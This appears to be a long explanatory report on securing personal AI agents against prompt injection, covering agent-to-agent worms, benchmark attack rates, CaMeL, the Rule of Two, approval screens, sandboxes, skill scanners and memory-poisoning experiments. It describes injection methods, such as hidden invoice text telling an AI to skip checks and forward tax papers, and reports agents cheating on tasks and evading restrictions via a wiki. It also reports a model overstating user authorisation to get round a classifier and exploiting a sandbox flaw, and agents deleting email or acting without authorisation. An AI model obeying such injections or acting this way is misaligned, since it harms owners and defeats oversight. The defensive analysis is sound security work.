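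Results varied by model and setting. In a simulated team of six coding agents, a message about AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Xakep reports that in the chain tests GPT-5.4 was as vulnerable as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 found the message in its own SOUL.md file, deleted it and warned the agent it was talking to. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were the easiest to infect.

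Adding a one-paragraph warning about such messages to the agent's instructions almost stopped the spread. The researchers tried more than 150 variants against Haiku 4.5 with the warning, and none infected more than one agent in a chain. Written rules did less against AgentWorm, where the strictest rules lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. The two studies used different models and attacks, but one likely reason for the difference is that AgentWorm's text ends up in the same trusted file as the rules, so the model has to choose which to follow.

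### Has this happened outside a laboratory?

A news search in early December 2026 found no reports of worms spreading between AI agents outside tests and demonstrations. This is weak evidence that no outbreak has occurred, because a single search could easily miss one that nobody had noticed or reported.

The closest thing to a worm on a live product is a demonstration with Microsoft Copilot for Word. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document, and that Copilot copied them into any new document that used it as a source. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March, but two attempted fixes failed and Måløy published the findings after 144 days. The worm spreads only when people reuse infected documents, which would slow it down.

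OpenAI found prompt injections that copy themselves in its own tests and disclosed them on 25 September. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that replied to an email and included the whole original message, including the injection. The tests used GPT-5.5 and research versions of GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation, and its examples show one agent copying an injection but don't show a second agent following the copy.

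Agents have passed harmful methods to each other on the open internet. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* carries a Reuters report that, from May 2026, OpenAI's agents used a German programmers' wiki as a message board to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting round restrictions. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used the wiki to coordinate, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*. These weren't personal agents, and the reports don't describe text that made each agent that read it pass it on.

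### One fault, many agents

Outside the laboratory, an attack has already spread from a shared source. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used an AI system to sort incoming problem reports. On 28 January 2026, an attacker filed a report with an instruction hidden in its title. By also exploiting several other flaws, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline release. The release installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

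The number of those machines affected depended on how many people installed the release, and no machine had to infect another. Similarly, the reach of a hostile heartbeat document depends on how many agents fetch it. The contact arithmetic doesn't apply, and persuading agents to distrust each other wouldn't have helped.

The shared source of an error can also be the model, even if no attacker has tampered with anything. In the shopping tests by Louck and colleagues, upgrading from one Gemini model to its successor made the agent much more likely to accept false product claims. A company that moved all its customers to the newer model on the same day would have made all their agents easier to mislead. Moving a few customers first limits the damage if someone checks how their agents behave.

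### Errors that can't be undone

The cost of an error depends on whether anyone can reverse it before somebody relies on it.

| What the agent did | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|
| Wrote a bad draft | Yes, by deleting it before anyone sends it |
| Moved email to the trash | Usually, until the mail service empties the trash |
| Deleted files permanently | Only with a backup |
| Transferred money | Only if the bank or the recipient returns it |
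| Made a phone call | No. The owner can ring back with a correction, but the other person may already have acted |

Yue had asked for suggestions, which do no harm unless someone acts on them, but the agent trashed and archived emails. Many of those emails were probably recoverable. Permanent deletion would have been much worse, even if the agent had lost the same instruction and reasoned the same way.

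An error is harder to reverse once it has spread. An owner can correct a wrong account number in a draft in seconds. Once the agent has sent it to a relative, whose own agent saves it and pays a bill with it, the owner has to find each copy and try to recover the money. Cutting off the agent's access can prevent further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. The AI Incident Database records that Katie Jacobs Stanton, a user of the agent Instinct, disconnected it from her email in August 2026 after it took an action she hadn't authorised.

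A delay before an action takes effect gives the owner time to cancel it. Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening, and a ten-minute delay might have saved the whole inbox. The same delay would not help an owner who is asleep when the agent transfers money during a heartbeat run at three in the morning.

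## Limiting what untrusted text can make an agent do

A delay gives an owner time to cancel an action the agent has already chosen. Developers can also intervene earlier by training the model to ignore commands in untrusted content, filtering that content before the model reads it, tracking where each piece of data came from, or restricting what the agent can do.

| Defence | What it can stop | What it leaves |
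|---|---|---|
| **Training**, in the model | Hidden commands like those it met in training | False statements and unfamiliar attacks |
| **Filters**, before the model | Commands the filter recognises | False statements and well-disguised commands |
| **Data tracking**, around the model | Commands that would add steps to a task or send data to the wrong place | A wrong amount where the task needs an amount |
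| **Permissions and approval**, at the action | Anything outside the limits, whatever caused it | Bad actions within the limits |

Training and filters do little to stop an ordinary-looking request from a forged sender. Permissions and approval requirements limit the damage from forged senders, false memories and errors passed on by other agents, because they apply to an action regardless of why the agent chose it.

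### Training and the figures for late 2026

Developers typically train a model against prompt injection by collecting attacks, giving the model tasks that contain them, and rewarding it for finishing the tasks without obeying the injected commands. Google lists this kind of adversarial training among its defences for Gemini in its office apps. The model learns that commands in an email are usually out of place. The same training helps much less with false statements, such as a fraudulent new account number in an invoice, because they look like normal content.

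The best comparison between companies comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people try to make agents follow hidden commands. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such competition. Their team included people from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Gray Swan turned the most widely effective attacks into a benchmark, and AI companies now cite it in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

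Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks intended to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. The July figures below come from an earlier version of the benchmark and are quoted by the security technologist Bruce Schneier in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

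| Model | Version of the benchmark | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 20.0% |

The September rate on a single attempt was 0.1% for Fable 5.1 and 0.4% for Opus 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best of the models from other companies. Most of those models scored between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts.

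Results from the two versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. Opus 5's rate more than doubled between July and September, when the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic changed how it ran its own models. Test conditions also differed between companies. Claude ran without protections specific to prompt injection, while Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include such protections.

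Fable 5.1's average also combines results that differ by type of task. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used tools. The screen figure is more relevant to a personal agent that clicks through websites for its owner, and the tool figure to one that fetches mail through a tool.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time when they came directly through the chat and 3.77% when they came through tools and outside content. The second figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads email, but it can't be compared with Gray Swan's because the two tests used different attacks.

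These figures are all a little old. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

### A stronger attacker, and a filter that backfired

A fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how well a model resists an attacker who keeps adapting. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, called Shade, on a set of test scenarios and gives it 200 attempts at each. In 40 coding scenarios, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1. A newer version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87% against the same model, so published success rates depend on the attacker as well as the model. Anthropic considers the newer test far easier for the attacker than real life, because Shade practised on the scenarios it was tested on.

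Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. They cut the newer attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The probes make each attempt less likely to work but do much less to stop an attacker who can make 200 attempts.

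A different filter made the agent less secure. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for dangerous hacking requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Many of the coding attacks triggered the classifier, and every successful attack by the newer Shade occurred when the older model answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, although those attacks may have been milder. An owner who chooses an agent because its model resists attacks may therefore get some answers from a less resistant one.

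Anthropic also has a classifier that checks outgoing actions, which its products combine with the probes in a setting called auto mode. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The attacks were written for an older model, Opus 4.7, so this test is easier than one in which the attacker adapts to auto mode.

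### One hundred attempts at 1%

If each attempt has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With p at 1% and n at 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, the same 63% as for one email sent to 100 agents.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
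| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Cutting the attack success rate by a factor of ten is useful because the attacker then needs about ten times as many attempts, but sending more emails costs little.

Measurements support the usual reply that real attempts aren't independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rate would be about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so further attempts in the resistant scenarios added little. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, where the rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Independent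 attempts would have reached 99% by the 24th.

Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also increase the chance of detection. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker permanently blocked. An attacker who never gives up then has a 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) chance of eventually succeeding, or about 17%. If the chance of being blocked after each failure is 20%, this falls to about 5%.

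An attack's cost also affects whether it is worth attempting. If a successful false invoice brings in $240, each attempt earns the criminal an average of $2.40 at a 1% success rate, or 24 cents at 0.1%. An ordinary email costs far less than either amount, but breaking into a real plumber's mailbox may cost more. A lower success rate could therefore make the more convincing attacks unprofitable while crude ones remain profitable.

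These replies are strongest when a criminal keeps trying one owner, and weaker when the criminal sends one email to each of a hundred owners, because an owner who blocks the sender doesn't protect the other 99. A mail provider or agent maker could notice the pattern across accounts, but only if it is looking for it and the emails are similar. Detection and blocking also don't stop a criminal from practicing on a private copy of the agent.

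### Paying a bill under CaMeL

Training and filters are meant to stop a model from obeying instructions in untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) to limit what can happen if the model obeys them anyway. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, traces the design to Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model to plan and another to read untrusted content. CaMeL adds labels that record where each piece of data came from.

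Suppose the owner writes, "Pay the bill in the plumber's latest email."

1. The planning model receives the owner's sentence and a list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
email = find_latest_email(sender = "plumber")
bill  = read_bill(email)      # an account number and an amount
send_payment(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email.
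3. The interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools. This model can only fill in the fields the program needs, an account number and an amount.
4. The interpreter labels both values with their source, the email, and with who is allowed to see them.
5. Before the payment goes out, the interpreter checks it against a policy. Suppose the policy allows payments of up to $300 to accounts the owner has already saved. If the account in the email is one of these, the payment goes through. Otherwise the interpreter stops and asks the owner.

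Suppose the invoice contains hidden white text with instructions for any AI system to skip its checks and forward the owner's tax papers. The reading model might follow them, but it has no tool for sending papers, and its output can't add a line to the program. The policy check runs in ordinary code that doesn't read the invoice.

The white text could still make the reading model return the wrong account number. *CaMeLoT* says an injection "can only alter the value bound to a variable". The policy catches the wrong number if the owner hasn't saved that account. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a similar attack that changes a recipient's address. It also reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

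### Why a false bill can still pass

CaMeL tracks where the $240 figure came from, but it can't verify that the plumber did $240 worth of work. If the plumber bills twice for the same visit, the second payment still goes through because the account is on the saved list and the amount is below $300.

A criminal's false bill can also get paid if the policy is loose. An owner who hires a lot of tradespeople may get tired of approving each new account and allow small payments to anyone. Under a strict policy, the interpreter would need the owner's approval to pay the criminal's account, but the owner might give it, believing that the plumber had changed banks. CaMeL would still have helped, because the criminal would have had to fool a person, but the owner would lose the $240.

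An email's contents can also affect which steps of the plan run. If the owner says "pay it today if it's overdue, otherwise on Friday", the plan has two branches, and the due date in the email determines which one runs. A false due date can make the agent pay today, before the real invoice arrives.

### What CaMeL costs and who has built it

The planning model can't read the email, so the owner's request has to contain enough information to write a plan. The model can plan for "Pay the bill" but not for "Deal with whatever my sister needs", because those steps depend on what she wrote. A personal agent gets many requests like the second, and an owner who has to spell out each step may save little effort by using the agent.

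In the original tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The gap is small, but AgentDojo's instructions are fairly explicit, so the gap could be wider for an agent that gets vague ones. Somebody also has to write policies that are strict enough to stop the false bill without making the agent constantly ask for approval.

Most implementations so far are research software. Google's researchers released the original code so that others could reproduce their results, and warned that it might contain bugs. *CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, adds rules about the order of events, which software can check before the plan runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, from October 2026, applies CaMeL to several agents working together, including one that queries a database and one that coordinates the others. Text contaminated by an injection reaches each agent as tool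 output, which the agent does not allow to change its plan. The paper predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It is unclear whether any of the main consumer agents works this way.

### The Rule of Two

A developer who can't rebuild an agent around CaMeL can apply a simpler test. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

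- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval.

An agent that reads email and pays bills has all three. The developer could remove any one property:

| Property removed | What the agent still does | What the owner gives up |
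|---|---|---|
| A | Reads mail only from senders the owner has listed, and pays their bills | Bills from anyone new |
| B | Reads new bills, with no access to the rest of the inbox or the payment account | Payment, and any comparison with earlier invoices |
| C | Reads the bill and prepares a payment for the owner to approve | Payment while the owner is away |

Removing C loses the least. Removing A gives less protection than it seems to, because a criminal who has broken into the plumber's mailbox can send email from a listed address.

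The developer could also split the job between two sessions, one that reads the email and one that makes the payment. This only works if the first session can pass only an account number and an amount to the second. If it passes a free-text summary instead, the summary could include a command hidden in the email.

A commentary on Meta's post, also called *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises two problems that are especially awkward for personal agents. Private mail and spam share an inbox, so an agent can't easily get access to private data (B) without also processing untrusted text (A). It is also unclear whether changing state or communicating externally (C) includes changes to the agent's own notes. If it doesn't, an agent that reads strangers' mail and private files but can't send anything complies with the rule, yet it could save a hostile note for a later session that can make payments.

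Meta acknowledges that the rule addresses the worst results of prompt injection but doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. An agent can therefore follow the rule and still accept a false bill as genuine. Meta also concedes that the rule fits badly with background processes, which include overnight heartbeat runs, because asking a person is disruptive or doesn't work.

### What an approval screen has to show

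Both CaMeL and the Rule of Two pass the hard cases to the owner, so a lot depends on what the owner sees. "Pay the plumber $240?" is a poor question, because the owner does want to pay the plumber. To catch the false invoice, the screen would need to show:

- the amount, and the name the bank holds for the account
- whether the owner has paid this account before, and if not, which account the plumber used last time
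- where the account number came from, such as an email that arrived that morning
- whether the owner can get the money back

Ordinary code should fill in these details from the payment request itself. If the model writes the summary, an injection that has changed the payment can change the summary to match. In the camera example by Aviv and colleagues, the user signed a mandate for $80 after reading an explanation from the merchant.

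The owner's approval also has to come through a channel the agent can't write to. An agent with access to the inbox can click an approval link in an email, and one that reads text messages can enter a code sent by text. A "yes" in the chat is safer only if the software can verify that the owner typed it. An approval screen in a phone app that requires a fingerprint is better, as long as the agent can't operate the phone.

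The model also shouldn't decide whether it has permission. Software that keeps its own record of approvals doesn't have to rely on the model's account of them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. During internal use, it also worked around a classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and no attacker was involved.

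### Prompts that people wave through

Even a good approval screen fails if the owner stops reading it. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that constant approval requests tire people and make them pay less attention to what they authorise. Meta also warns about users who confirm requests without checking them.

Suppose an agent makes 40 payments a month and one false bill gets through every two years. If the agent asks the owner to approve every payment, the owner sees 960 requests in that time, and 959 of them are fine. An owner who has tapped "yes" several hundred times in a row is unlikely to study the next request. If the agent asks only about payments to new accounts, and there are two of those a month, the false bill is one of 48 requests. The owner is much more likely to notice it, but no longer checks payments to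 familiar accounts.

A classifier can approve some actions in the user's place, as in Anthropic's auto mode, now the default in its coding product. Unlike a person, it doesn't get tired, but it looks for actions that seem dangerous, so it could miss a harmful payment that looks ordinary, such as $240 to a plumber. A-VIP, the shopping defence by Louck and colleagues, errs in the other direction by interrupting some legitimate purchases.

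### Caps, read-only access, separate accounts and sandboxes

Limits on what the agent can do work even when the owner isn't paying attention.

A spending cap needs a time period as well as an amount, because a cap on each purchase alone would let the agent buy the same $140 drill twice. With a cap of $300 a week, an owner who checks the statement once a month could lose about $1,300 before noticing. A separate account for the agent limits the total loss to its balance, unless the owner has set it to refill automatically or the bank allows an overdraft.

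Read-only access stops the agent from sending, deleting or paying through that connection. This protects against commands and false statements in untrusted text, as well as the agent's own mistakes, which is why several banks have chosen it for outside agents. But the agent can still leak an inbox's contents, including login codes, if it has another way to send them.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files a program can open and which network addresses it can reach. Surrounding software enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. The agent can work freely inside the sandbox, so it requests approval less often. Sandboxes can have flaws, and an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit one to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

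A sandbox does very little to prevent unwanted payments. If the agent has a working card number and permission to reach a shop's website, the sandbox lets the order through like any other permitted traffic, and the shop receives a valid card. Exame notes, citing Anthropic's technical guidance, that permission to connect covers the whole destination, not just the operation the owner intended. An agent allowed to reach a bank's website to check a balance can also reach the transfer page. Only the bank, the card issuer or a program that holds the credential can distinguish a balance check from a transfer.

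Each kind of harm needs its own limit. A sandbox protects the owner's files, a spending cap limits financial losses, and a list of permitted recipients protects against leaks by email. Protecting the agent's memory and skills requires separate controls on what it may write to memory and which skills it may install.

### Should an agent have email and money at all?

Security researchers disagree about whether owners should give agents access to email, payments and the telephone yet. Opponents argue that nobody can guarantee an agent will resist prompt injection. Schneier wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). On that view, an inbox is about the worst place to put an agent. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based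 prompt injection*.

Sophos assumes that companies already run agents with all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and concentrates on limiting what a hijacked agent can do. AI developers point to falling attack success rates. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 the company's least injectable model yet and "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder reports that the model resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Without safeguards, however, attacks succeeded against it in 7 of the 110 browser scenarios in Anthropic's September card.

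Cherny has a product to sell, but the figures show progress. In July 2026, Schneier maintained that prevention is impossible in general but accepted that blocking has become much better in specific cases. These claims can both be true, because an attack success rate of 0.1% per attempt is a great improvement on 5% but means some attacks can still succeed.

How much a rare failure matters is still disputed, and depends on the kind of access. The evidence supports letting an agent read mail from known senders, draft replies for the owner to send, and make small payments to accounts the owner has saved, from a separate balance the owner could afford to lose. It doesn't support unattended payments to new accounts, because even a model that never followed a hidden command could still mistake a fake bill for a real one.

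Email access may be harder to grant safely than payment access. An owner can limit payment losses to $200 by giving the agent a separate account that holds only that much. Sending a passport scan or a medical letter to a stranger does harm that the owner can't cap in this way, because they can't get the document back.

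## Controlling changes to an agent's instructions

Spending caps and lists of permitted recipients apply regardless of an agent's instructions, but within those limits the instructions determine what the agent does. Its owner therefore also needs some control over how the instructions change. Makers of ordinary software face a similar problem whenever they release an update, and they rely on four main protections.

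| Protection | What it guarantees for a program | What remains when the update is prose for a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Signing:** the publisher signs each release | The release came from the holder of the key, and nobody has altered it since | The same guarantee |
| **Version pinning:** the computer stays on a chosen version | The same code runs until someone chooses another version | The text stays the same, but a different model may act on it differently |
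| **Staged release:** a few users get the update first | A fault reaches few people before the maker notices | Fewer agents get a bad instruction, but it may cause no visible fault |
| **Rollback:** the computer returns to an earlier version | The old code runs again | The old text returns, but copies in the agent's memory remain |

A signature shows who released an instruction, but not whether it is safe to follow. The same is true of software. For example, the malicious SolarWinds updates carried the company's genuine signature. Irregular recommends signed skills but notes that they address only one class of risk, because an agent with only harmless, correctly signed tools still reads strangers' posts and messages.

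Pinning is weaker for prose instructions because the agent's behaviour also depends on the model. The provider may upgrade the model while the skill stays pinned, and in the shopping tests by Louck and colleagues, one model upgrade made the agent much easier to mislead.

Staged release works only if somebody notices the fault before the update reaches every agent. A broken program often crashes and sends its maker a report, but an agent that obeys an instruction to copy invoices to a stranger may finish its task normally. To catch this, the publisher would have to give the first updated agents test tasks and check what they did. Staging also does not protect against a hostile publisher, who can skip it.

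### Three ways to follow a document

Suppose a household-budgeting service publishes instructions for paying bills, and an agent that follows them checks for updates every four hours. The instructions include the sentence "Ask the owner before paying a new account." An update changes this to "Ask the owner before paying a new account more than $300." The service may have made the change because customers complained about too many prompts, or an intruder may have made it. Either way, the agent can now pay a criminal's fake $240 plumbing invoice without asking.

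If the agent follows the live address, it adopts the new sentence at its next check. If the owner has pinned a reviewed copy by its hash, ordinary code compares the hash of each new download with the saved one, and the agent keeps using the old copy if they differ. The third option is to show the owner the old and new sentences side by side and adopt the change only if the owner approves it.

| Method | Delay before a change takes effect | Owner's effort | What can still go wrong |
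|---|---|---|---|
| Live address | Up to four hours | None | The agent adopts every change, including an intruder's |
| Pinned copy | Indefinite | One careful reading | Useful corrections don't arrive either |
| Differences shown first | Until the owner looks | A few minutes per change | The owner approves a change without realising what it does |

Signing the instructions would help against the intruder, unless the intruder also had the signing key. It wouldn't help if the service made the change itself. Showing the owner what changed could help in both cases, but the new sentence looks reasonable, and many owners would approve it.

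The time spent on reviews also adds up. If a document changes weekly and each review takes five minutes, the owner spends over four hours a year on it. Twenty such documents would take about 87 hours. Reviewing only changes that affect payments, recipients or approvals would be more practical, but software can't reliably identify them, because an update to a skill for formatting letters can add a sentence about payments. Ordinary code could flag such an update if skills had to declare which powers they use and the agent's software enforced the declarations. Li and colleagues point out that the Agent Skills standard has a way to declare capabilities but doesn't require anyone to enforce the declarations.

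Pinning also has to cover the content, not just the version's name. According to Astro's *docs/lockfile*, a pinned reference in Rosie, a tool for installing skills, stays the same while its hash can change. Even a fixed hash covers only the files it was calculated from. AIR's web-design skill would have passed a hash check because the harmful text was on a web page it linked to.

### Updates and scanning on ClawHub

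ClawHub and OpenClaw now offer several of these protections. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes each published version of a skill as an immutable record, so a publisher must release a new version to change the text. Owners can choose which version to install. OpenClaw records hashes of the installed files and, according to its *Skills CLI*, won't overwrite files that have changed since installation unless the owner forces the update.

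These checks rely on ClawHub's records instead of a signature made with the publisher's own key, so somebody who takes over a publisher's account could release a new version that passes them. A recorded hash also protects users only if the software compares it with the download. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (April 2026) reported that OpenClaw could install plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing this comparison.

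Before downloading a community skill, OpenClaw checks ClawHub's verdict. It blocks skills marked malicious, but if the verdict is "Review" it prints a link to the audit and downloads the skill anyway. Official publishers are exempt from the check, which saves effort but means a hijacked official account could do more damage than an unknown one.

The verdict comes from ClawScan, ClawHub's own system, which assesses whether a skill's powers fit its stated purpose. ClawScan also uses results from the scanners SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G and the malware service VirusTotal. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* warns that a pass doesn't guarantee safety. A.I.G, for example, can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub currently rejects any skill that contains them.

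*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, July 2026) tested a scanner on 1,650 skills, about 150 of them malicious. The scanner looks for 530 suspicious patterns and sends only the passages around a match to a language model, by default GPT-5.4-mini. It caught 77% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones, or about 17. Two existing scanners wrongly flagged 17% and 50% of the harmless skills, so many that people would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

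SkillGate still missed about 35 malicious skills. With its default settings, a skill that matches none of the patterns goes through without the model reading it, so a polite sentence about raising an approval limit would probably pass. The researchers also assumed an attacker who didn't know about the scanner. But SkillGate is open source, so a criminal can download it and revise a skill until it passes.

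### Warnings and checklists inside the agent

Wang and colleagues, who poisoned the files of a live OpenClaw agent in April 2026, also tested defences on it. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model on which their attacks had worked best, and tried adding three kinds of text:

- **Facts in MEMORY.md**, such as a note that refunds are irreversible.
- **Principles in AGENTS.md**, such as confirming before acting on outside systems.
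- **A security skill called GuardianClaw**, with a checklist to run through before any consequential action. It asks, for example, whether the owner clearly requested the action and whether anyone can undo it.

The table shows how often the harmful action went ahead without confirmation.

| Defence | No poisoning | Knowledge poisoned | Identity poisoned | Capability poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
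| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Principles | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist did best in every column, but attacks through poisoned skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to scripts, which run without the model reading them. The numbers fit that explanation, since 14 of the 26 attacks through skills hid the harmful step in a script. If all 14 still worked, they would account for 54 of the 63.8 percentage points, leaving only two or three successes among the 12 attacks that used the skill's text.

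Installing the checklist alone achieved little, because the agent didn't load it on its own, even before sensitive actions. Attacks still succeeded 72% to 83% of the time. The good results required loading the checklist at the start of each session. Those results may slightly overstate its benefit, because the checklist warns about phrases such as "the usual", and one of the test attacks asked for "the usual refund pass".

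### The file lock

The same team then tried to keep hostile changes out of the files. They added a paragraph to AGENTS.md instructing the agent to show its owner any proposed lasting change to its memory, persona or rules, and to wait for approval before writing it. They sent the agent hostile requests and matching legitimate ones, such as noting a contact's details, and measured how often the files changed.

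| Model | Hostile, no lock | Hostile, with lock | Legitimate, no lock | Legitimate, with lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

On average, the share of hostile changes accepted fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate changes accepted also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues see this as a basic trade-off between learning and safety. The files that let an agent learn its owner's habits are also the ones an attacker wants to change, and in their view current models can't reliably tell legitimate changes from hostile ones.

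The trade-off is real, but this test probably exaggerates it. Under the lock, the agent had to propose each change and wait, and the paper describes no step in which an owner replied. An agent that followed the instruction perfectly would therefore have scored 0% on both legitimate and hostile requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 almost did. Their low scores on legitimate changes show that they waited, not that they mistook a friend's phone number for an attack. If an owner had been answering, most legitimate changes could have gone through after one reply each, and hostile ones would have succeeded as often as the owner approved them.

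The lock was a paragraph in one of the files it was meant to protect, and it worked only if the model followed it, so this wasn't a fair test of enforced permissions either. Sonnet 4.5 still made about one in six of the hostile changes. With an enforced lock, the operating system would refuse any write from the agent's account until the owner had approved it on a screen the agent couldn't operate. That should bring unapproved changes close to zero on any model, as long as the agent had no other way to edit the files.

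If the owner must approve every change, an agent that learns the owner's preferences overnight can't save them until morning, and an owner who receives a dozen proposals at once might approve them all without checking them. A compromise is to let the agent save ordinary observations without approval, in a place where they can't be used to authorise actions, and to require approval for new rules, recipients and payment details.

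When OpenClaw introduced its Skill Workshop in June 2026, an agent had to submit each skill it wrote for itself as a proposal, which took effect only if someone applied it. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, changes now apply immediately by default. The software saves the previous version first, blocks changes in which its security scanner finds a critical problem, and lets the owner undo the rest. An owner who wants to review changes from background learning first can switch to a "propose" mode, which saves them as drafts and shows what each edit would change in an existing skill.

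Letting the owner undo changes is less trouble than requiring approval for them, but it works only if the owner notices the changes. OpenClaw shows background changes in its own control screen, but notices in chat apps are off by default, so an owner who talks to the agent only through WhatsApp could easily miss them.

### Where a memory came from

A record of provenance can protect memory without asking the owner about every line. OpenClaw now gives each entry in its memory index one of four origins:

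- **Owner:** the owner typed it in a trusted channel.
- **Agent:** the agent worked it out from something the owner provided.
- **Untrusted:** it came from outside, for example from a web page or another person in a group chat.
- **System:** it came from automatic instructions such as the heartbeat prompt.

Ordinary code assigns the labels and stores them in a database, separately from the text. A sender therefore can't give an email the owner's label by claiming in the text to be the owner.

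OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes how the labels affect what the agent remembers. The agent writes observations in daily notes, which the software doesn't load automatically into later sessions. A background process called dreaming then selects notes for MEMORY.md, based partly on how often they have been useful. Before passing the candidates to a model, the software drops those with untrusted or system origins. Notes from separate heartbeat sessions don't qualify either.

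A stranger's new account number for the plumber could then stay in the daily notes without reaching MEMORY.md. The agent could still find it by searching, but would receive it marked as untrusted. This is much better than the unsourced line that caused the trouble earlier, though some gaps remain:

- Once a tool reports that its result came from the network, the software treats everything the agent writes in that turn as untrusted. A tool that doesn't report this has no such effect.
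- The mark clears when the owner sends another message, although the stranger's text may still be in the context window. If the owner then asks the agent to save anything useful, the agent might save the claim under a better label.
- The heartbeat runs in the main session by default, and it is unclear whether the ban on heartbeat notes works there.
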